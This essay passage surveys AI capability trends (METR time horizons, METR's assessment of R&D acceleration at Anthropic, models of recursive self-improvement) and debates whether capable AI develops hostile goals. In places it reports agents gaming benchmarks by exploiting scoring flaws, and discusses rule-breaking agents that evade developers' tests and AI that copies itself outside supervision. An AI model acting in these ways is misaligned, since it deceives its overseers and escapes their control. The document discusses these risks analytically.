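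A more direct weakness of the trend is that one doubling may be harder than another. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was in that easier range. Growth since then has been above it, so it is more impressive than a straight line on the chart would suggest.

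Small differences in the doubling time soon lead to large differences in the horizon. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles six times in two years and reaches 12 × 2⁶ = 768 hours, or about four and a half months of full-time work. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and reaches about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. The horizon is about six times as long on the faster trend.

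The starting point is even less certain than the rate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of over 12. At four months per doubling, going from the low end to the high end would take more than 14 months.

Forecasters who relied on the slower trend have already underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. By early March the leading model's horizon was about 12 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

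### Has progress sped up?

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a broader measure is useful. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. This requires a way to compare a model that did well on an easy test with one that did moderately well on a hard test. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch AI models the chance that model i answers question j correctly as σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Because the method estimates abilities and difficulties together, harder tests can extend the scale after models have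 mastered the old ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150. That is a gain of about 17 points a year. The points have no natural meaning, but Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five of them correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If so, 17 points a year means a doubling about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

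Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted the following six months, to avoid favouring the most flexible curve. The ECI, METR's horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the shape of the trend is still uncertain.

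The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the result. But the data included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a change in the trend. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. Its study is good evidence of a speed-up in those fields but weak evidence about others.

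Claude Mythos Preview at first looked like a further acceleration. On its developer Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, roughly on trend for the industry. Both figures rest on Anthropic's data, and they are compatible if Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Todd also suspected an unusually large increase in training compute, because the model cost about five times as much to use. He estimated that its 80% horizon should be around six hours and considered the result important to watch. Naam gives a figure of four hours. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's later study inside Anthropic found that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before, though the company redacted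 the most important evidence.

### Test results and real work

METR compares its tasks to work that a new employee or a freelancer could do without knowing the project. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the material, and they often involve other people. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely include penalties for mistakes or require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently. He also considers METR's sample of human workers so small and biased that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace people in such jobs. That goes too far, because errors in the human times could create the trend only if they changed systematically over the series. His point about unrealistic tasks is stronger, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier work.

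Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 results, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

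Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that someone will accept. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Agents may also pass without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to detect such cheating and corrects the scores, so its measurements depend partly on how much cheating it catches.

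Reliability is another problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. If a job requires ten tasks to succeed, and their chances of success are independent, an agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time finishes the job only 11% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that it expects a similar trend there because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

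Results from inside AI companies can test that expectation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but they cover work its researchers wanted done.

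METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the odds of success improved much more on long tasks than the formula implies they did on short ones. Two groups of tasks are too few for a proper fit, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's results, also found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

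Naam puts the current 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement, because an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

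Which horizon matters depends on whether someone can quickly check the result. A programmer who can test a repair in a minute may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, since a failed attempt wastes little time. Someone who takes an agent's advice on a medical treatment may have no quick way to tell that it was wrong, so they need a much higher success rate.

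## Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Good's intelligence explosion would require AI systems to do the research that makes AI better. People still direct that research, but AI now writes code for it, helps to run experiments and completes some tasks alone. Some economic models predict that automating AI research and development (R&D) could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Other models predict a brief spurt that soon fades. The models differ mainly on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

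### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute. If a new version does the same work with half the compute, A has doubled. Let L be the research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers. A common model in economics then gives

growth rate of A = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The growth rate here is proportional, so at a steady rate A takes the same time to double however large it already is.

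The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and some tasks can't be divided. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A reduces A's growth rate to about 71% of what it was.

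If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last if β = 0.5, and about 15% more if β = 0.8.

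These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes a year, making the software about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) takes about 7.5 years when β is 0.5 and about 20 years when it is 0.8. When λ exceeds β, A becomes infinite at a fixed date in the model, which is just under 15 years in the β = 0.5 case. That can't happen, because any job needs some minimum amount of calculation. At best, the model describes the early part of the process.

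Progress could still jump even if λ were smaller than β. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with an AI workforce a hundred times as large. If λ = 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast. If β = 0.8, progress then slows, but A would have to grow a millionfold before the rate fell back to its original level. The software might well reach its limits before then. The pace keeps rising only if λ exceeds β, but a large enough workforce would produce a large and lasting speed-up either way, provided nothing else holds the research back.

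Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from history. If effort grows at a steady rate n and efficiency at a steady rate g, then the growth rate in the model stays constant only if λn = βg, so λ/β = g/n. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, the ratio is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6, which is enough for acceleration. But if we measure effort by the compute used in experiments, and that quadruples each year, the ratio is about 0.8, which is too low. The same history can therefore support either answer, depending on how we measure effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered it plausible that the returns are high enough for progress to accelerate, but they had to rely on very uncertain estimates.

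### What if the chips are the bottleneck?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. On fixed hardware, a larger AI workforce doesn't bring more chips for experiments, and it needs some of the chips to run on. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is the compute for experiments, and thinking and compute have equal weight, a standard formula for the effective research effort is

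R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and L then grows a hundredfold. If σ is 2, effective effort rises about 30-fold. As σ approaches 1, the increase approaches tenfold. If σ is 0.5, effective effort only doubles, and no number of extra researchers could make it more than double. The loop would then fail even if λ exceeded β, because extra efficiency would soon stop adding to the research effort while improvements kept getting harder to find.

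Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, compute and researchers were substitutes, so more thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the two were complements, so each was of little use without the other.

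The two results reflect different assumptions about how large an experiment must be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, better software lets the same chips run more tests, and the bottleneck eases as A grows. If they need a model close to the size of the leading one, each test gets bigger as the models do. Both kinds of experiment exist, and researchers may not know in advance which kind an idea needs. The estimates draw on only four companies and about a decade of data, which is too little to show which case is closer to the truth.

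Training also takes time. If a full training run takes three months, a company can't produce a much better model every month, however quickly its AI researchers have ideas. More efficient software could shorten the runs, or the company could keep updating an existing model. But a loop that has to wait for each new model to finish training will be slower than the basic formula implies.

Whitfill and Cunningham returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note on a new paper. METR describes the paper as modelling how AI may accelerate AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. A tool that doubles every researcher's productivity speeds up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, the better AI that results must raise productivity again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

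### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof. They predict that growth will accelerate and stay fast for a long time, which very few things in nature or the economy do. Like Whitfill and Wu, he worries about bottlenecks. He adds that good ideas tend to get harder to find, that physical limits eventually stop any growth, and that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the resources put into it.

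Thorstad cites a study of computer chips by Bloom and colleagues to show that ideas get harder to find. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Still, over about four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the model, that makes λ/β about 5, far above the 1 that the loop needs. If chips could have designed their successors without waiting for factories, the model implies that progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty.

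Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues give a ratio of about a third. Thorstad is therefore right that we cannot take the condition for granted, but to tell whether AI software meets it, we need to know how much harder ideas get to find, not just that they get harder.

His point about slowly rising intelligence raises a different difficulty. Ability in games like chess has tended to rise by roughly equal steps each time compute doubles, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds about ten steps rather than making a system a thousand times better. The loop can continue without intelligence doubling, because more efficient software can also run more copies at the same level. But a loop that mostly produced more copies could improve efficiency a great deal and still be slow to produce superintelligence. The compute bottleneck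 would also limit it more, since every copy would need compute to run experiments.

Thorstad wrote before anyone could measure AI's effect on the pace of work inside a leading developer. Someone has since measured it, but most people can see only part of the evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of those who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were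 closer to 1.3 or 3.

Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, the combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

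The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for whether METR chose the right way to analyse the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then look too high next to Anthropic's, and 1.4 would be too low an estimate for Anthropic.

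The starting date also matters, because METR's earlier period includes about a year before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Epoch AI traced the industry's earlier acceleration mostly to reasoning models, so growth may be unusually slow in a baseline that mixes them with older models. METR lists a low early growth rate and the index's focus on tasks with easily checked answers among its reasons for thinking it might have overestimated the acceleration. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months.

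Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models that METR had access to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

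### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but called this share very uncertain. On one simple reading, progress would still be about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help, and AI raises that to 1.9 times. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

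A doubling is surprisingly large, since much of AI progress comes from compute. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better software. If the contribution from compute stayed the same, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. With λ = 0.6, that would take about six times the research effort. Hiring could supply some of that effort, but AI would still have to multiply the researchers' output several times. If AI hasn't done that, either extra effort is more productive than in this example or the benchmark scores exaggerate the improvement.

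In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

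An earlier experiment by METR shows how wrong such answers can be. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 of their own tasks in the spring of 2025, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about productivity today, but it is still a good reason not to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

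People may also mean different things by productivity. An employee might use AI to make a chart in five minutes that would otherwise have taken an hour. If they wouldn't have bothered to make the chart without AI, they have gained much less than 55 minutes. This is a reason to ask about the value of people's work as well, which METR (2026) did in three different ways in a survey of AI users.

Counts of code don't depend on people's memory, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's effective output. Under one common formula, if coding makes up a share s of research, eight times the code produces 8^s times the research. Research output therefore doubles if coding is a third of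 the work and rises about 2.8 times if it is half.

Kwa's conclusion holds only if each new line of code is as good and as concise as the old ones, and others at METR disagree with it. A commenter on Kwa's post considered the case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of a researcher's time and then became instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects, with only twice as much code. The amount of code at Anthropic grew far more than that. Perhaps researchers now choose methods that use more code, or much of the new code adds little.

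METR learned from the interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. AI can therefore greatly speed up research before it can replace a researcher. In an earlier assessment, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### The evidence the public cannot see

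METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It also said that even with the full data, its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

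Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and that the information is commercially sensitive. These reasons are plausible, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the headline figure or is merely consistent with it.

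METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. However, Anthropic had been more cautious than METR in its public statements. In its August risk report, it estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In a private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

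METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

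McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. It had apparently not done so by 10 November, when Brinsa complained that the public had been given the conclusion without the evidence. Anthropic's analysis could be useful even without trade secrets, for example if it gave the growth rate for each quarter since October 2025. A single average for the year can't show whether the rate jumped once or is still climbing.

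### What OpenAI reports

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published its first account of how AI is accelerating its research. The company argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside AI companies. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

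Its November figures on real research tasks are more useful here than a benchmark. By October, agents succeeded at 35% of the four- to eight-hour tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose agents took over 35% of a project and did their part instantly. By Amdahl's law, the project would then finish at most 1/(1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.5 times as fast. With March's success rate of 13%, the limit would be about 1.15 times. Real projects could fall short of these limits because people have to check the agents' work and deal with their failures. They could also exceed them if AI helps people with the rest of the work.

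OpenAI has also rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained speed-up that delivered a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. By that standard, a High rating means that AI has become a strong assistant, as METR found at Anthropic, but not that it can improve itself without people.

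### The sceptical case

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the public might expect to see the effect. Naam argued in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI wasn't doing this, because on his reading the success of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks had been flat. Sceptics could also point to released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at these could see an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview.

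METR's report counters the argument based on public models, at least for Anthropic, because the acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included. In OpenAI's November figures, the success rate on the longer research tasks more than doubled between March and October, which also makes it harder to call the results on research tasks flat.

Neither set of figures resolves Naam's point about reliability, which is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks lags well behind METR's trend. METR found the acceleration in scores on well-specified tasks, and was unsure how far the gains extend to broader, messier ones. Choosing which problem to work on, or noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing, is harder to score than fixing a program. If models improve quickly at coding but slowly at judgement, people's judgement could come to limit how fast AI research goes.

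METR's result also doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself. The speed-up could be a one-time gain from using AI assistants throughout the company, after which progress continues at the new rate. In a self-sustaining loop, that rate would have to keep rising without help from faster growth in compute or staff. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and wasn't confident in its final view.

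Sceptical forecasts haven't done well so far this year. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risks of AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Both forecasts would be roughly right if the true figure were at the low end of METR's range.

### When do forecasters expect it?

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress, and they also predict different events. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This system can do any coding task that the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, such systems then automate the rest of AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. The scenario describes one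 course that the group considered plausible, rather than its average forecast.

thezvi considers METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of that scenario. The comparison needs some care, because *AI 2027* expresses AI's contribution as a multiplier on progress in algorithms, while METR measured how fast the finished models improve. As the earlier calculation showed, doubling the overall pace may require algorithms to improve three times as fast.

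Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its AI research Claude leads. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and AI might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, the automated share of work often rises quickly through the middle and then slows down, because the remaining work is the hardest to automate. Extrapolation is therefore more reliable for the first half of the research than for the last tenth.

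In October 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, forecast a much more demanding event. He put the chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of the sun's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He made this forecast three years before METR's report, so it doesn't reflect the latest evidence.

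In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and interviewed Christiano for that forecast, gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. He thought language models were less useful than their raw ability suggests because they don't build up experience as an employee does. If a developer can work around this by retraining its models often, AI research might speed up well before AI can learn as easily as a person. But if good research judgement depends on such experience, the lack of it would also slow AI's improvement of itself.

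In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The panel answered before METR published its findings, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

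These dates are for different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. A system could do nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2027, as Todd's extrapolation suggests, and still fail the panel's test because it was worse than the best professionals at negotiating a contract or running a school. The forecasts disagree more sharply about what would happen next. If automated research made AI improve many times faster, it would be very hard to explain why AI needed more than 20 further years to pass the panel's test.

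## Does greater capability bring goals hostile to people?

Greater capability doesn't by itself give a machine a goal, so anyone who expects very capable machines to be hostile needs a separate reason. Films such as *The Terminator* link the two by showing a machine that decides to rule or destroy people soon after it becomes clever enough.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2019 that there is no reason to expect greater capability to bring goals hostile to people. Their Scientific American essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, describes intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense helps a system pursue a goal that has to come from somewhere else.

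Animals got their basic goals from natural selection, since those that made no effort to stay alive would leave few offspring. Among our ancestors, who were often violent, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank and have more children. This may be why people find it natural to associate intelligence with ambition. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They also point out that female Asian elephants live in co-operative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight each other for mates. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

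AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of chess programs in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Developers have spent decades selecting these programs for playing strength. The programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than they used to be.

The chess programs show that ability can grow enormously without any desire for power. They are weaker evidence about AI agents that act in the world, because a chess program processes only the game and has no information about being switched off. Zador and LeCun also concluded that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. This assumes that we can give a machine the goals we intend, but even a machine without a survival instinct could have a goal its makers did not want.

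### Does competition select for selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection applies to AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. None of these requires genes or living things, and AI appears to meet all three. Models differ, developers base new models on old ones, and companies copy the models that do well and drop the rest.

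Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others. They need not intend this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would therefore become rarer. In business, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor only tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has all the same options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it.

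Some invented numbers show what this argument requires. Suppose 1% of the agents in use break rules, and these agents spread 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. The ratio of rule-breakers to others then grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, and after about 48 rounds half of all agents are rule-breakers. Now suppose developers also catch and withdraw a fraction q of the rule-breakers in each round. The factor becomes 1.1(1 − q). If q is more than one eleventh, or about 9%, this factor is less than 1 and the rule-breakers die out. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of agent will spread.

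*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) makes a similar objection by comparing AI to domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs, but breeders rarely let a dog that attacks people have puppies, so most dogs are friendly. People also decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks used a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then drew conclusions about selfishness that hold only when nobody guides the selection.

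Companies under pressure might still produce selfish AI by accident. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, considers this unlikely because customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. He adds that even hostile governments would not want a weapon that turned on its makers.

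The comparison with airlines works best for faults that customers can see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but someone who gets bad advice from an AI system may never find out that it was bad. As Hendrycks notes, a product can also spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't. Boudry himself mentions cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. He reasonably blames this harm on the pursuit of profit, not on blind evolution, but the example shows that people can select harmful products even when they are in full control. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI may be dangerous, since an army could select systems for how well they kill.

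People also need to know what they are selecting. In the calculation above, developers had to catch more than 9% of the rule-breakers, and an agent that understood their tests might avoid detection. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply holds for deliberate deception, but concealment could also spread without any plan, because the rule-breakers that a test happens to miss remain.

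The biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two colleagues have since raised another difficulty, in a paper discussed in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They argue that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might affect whether people stay in control, while farmers breed cows for traits that don't, such as the taste of their milk. They also note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different preferences is still selective breeding, and that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape.

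Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. In Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites and deception appeared even though nobody selected for them. If such programs spread outside a closed system, trying to remove them would favour the copies that were hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason to keep control over whether AI systems copy themselves, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary development will make them hostile.

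### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, however a system acquired either. Intelligence here means skill at finding effective ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his original 2012 statement, which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

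The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. An agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent. Otherwise, intelligence and goals can vary separately. Chess programs range from weak to unbeatable, and all of them are built to win. If a programmer reversed the scores a strong program gives to positions, it would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

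If equally intelligent agents can have opposite goals, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone whether it will be hostile or kind. Zador and LeCun used the claim that intelligence can serve any goal to reassure people, but it is very close to the thesis Bostrom used to warn them. They disagree with Bostrom about which goals AI systems will have.

The thesis can't settle that disagreement because it gives no probabilities. A book of any length could be in any language, but nearly all the books in a Lisbon bookshop may be in Portuguese. Predicting an AI system's goals requires knowing how training produces them, just as predicting a book's language requires knowing how the shop chooses its stock.

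### Does the argument use two senses of intelligence?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for the narrow kind of intelligence it describes, but they object to its use in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. As they reconstruct it, that argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

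Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. A superintelligence has what they call general intelligence, meaning it exceeds people in virtually every domain, which should include thinking about ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too.

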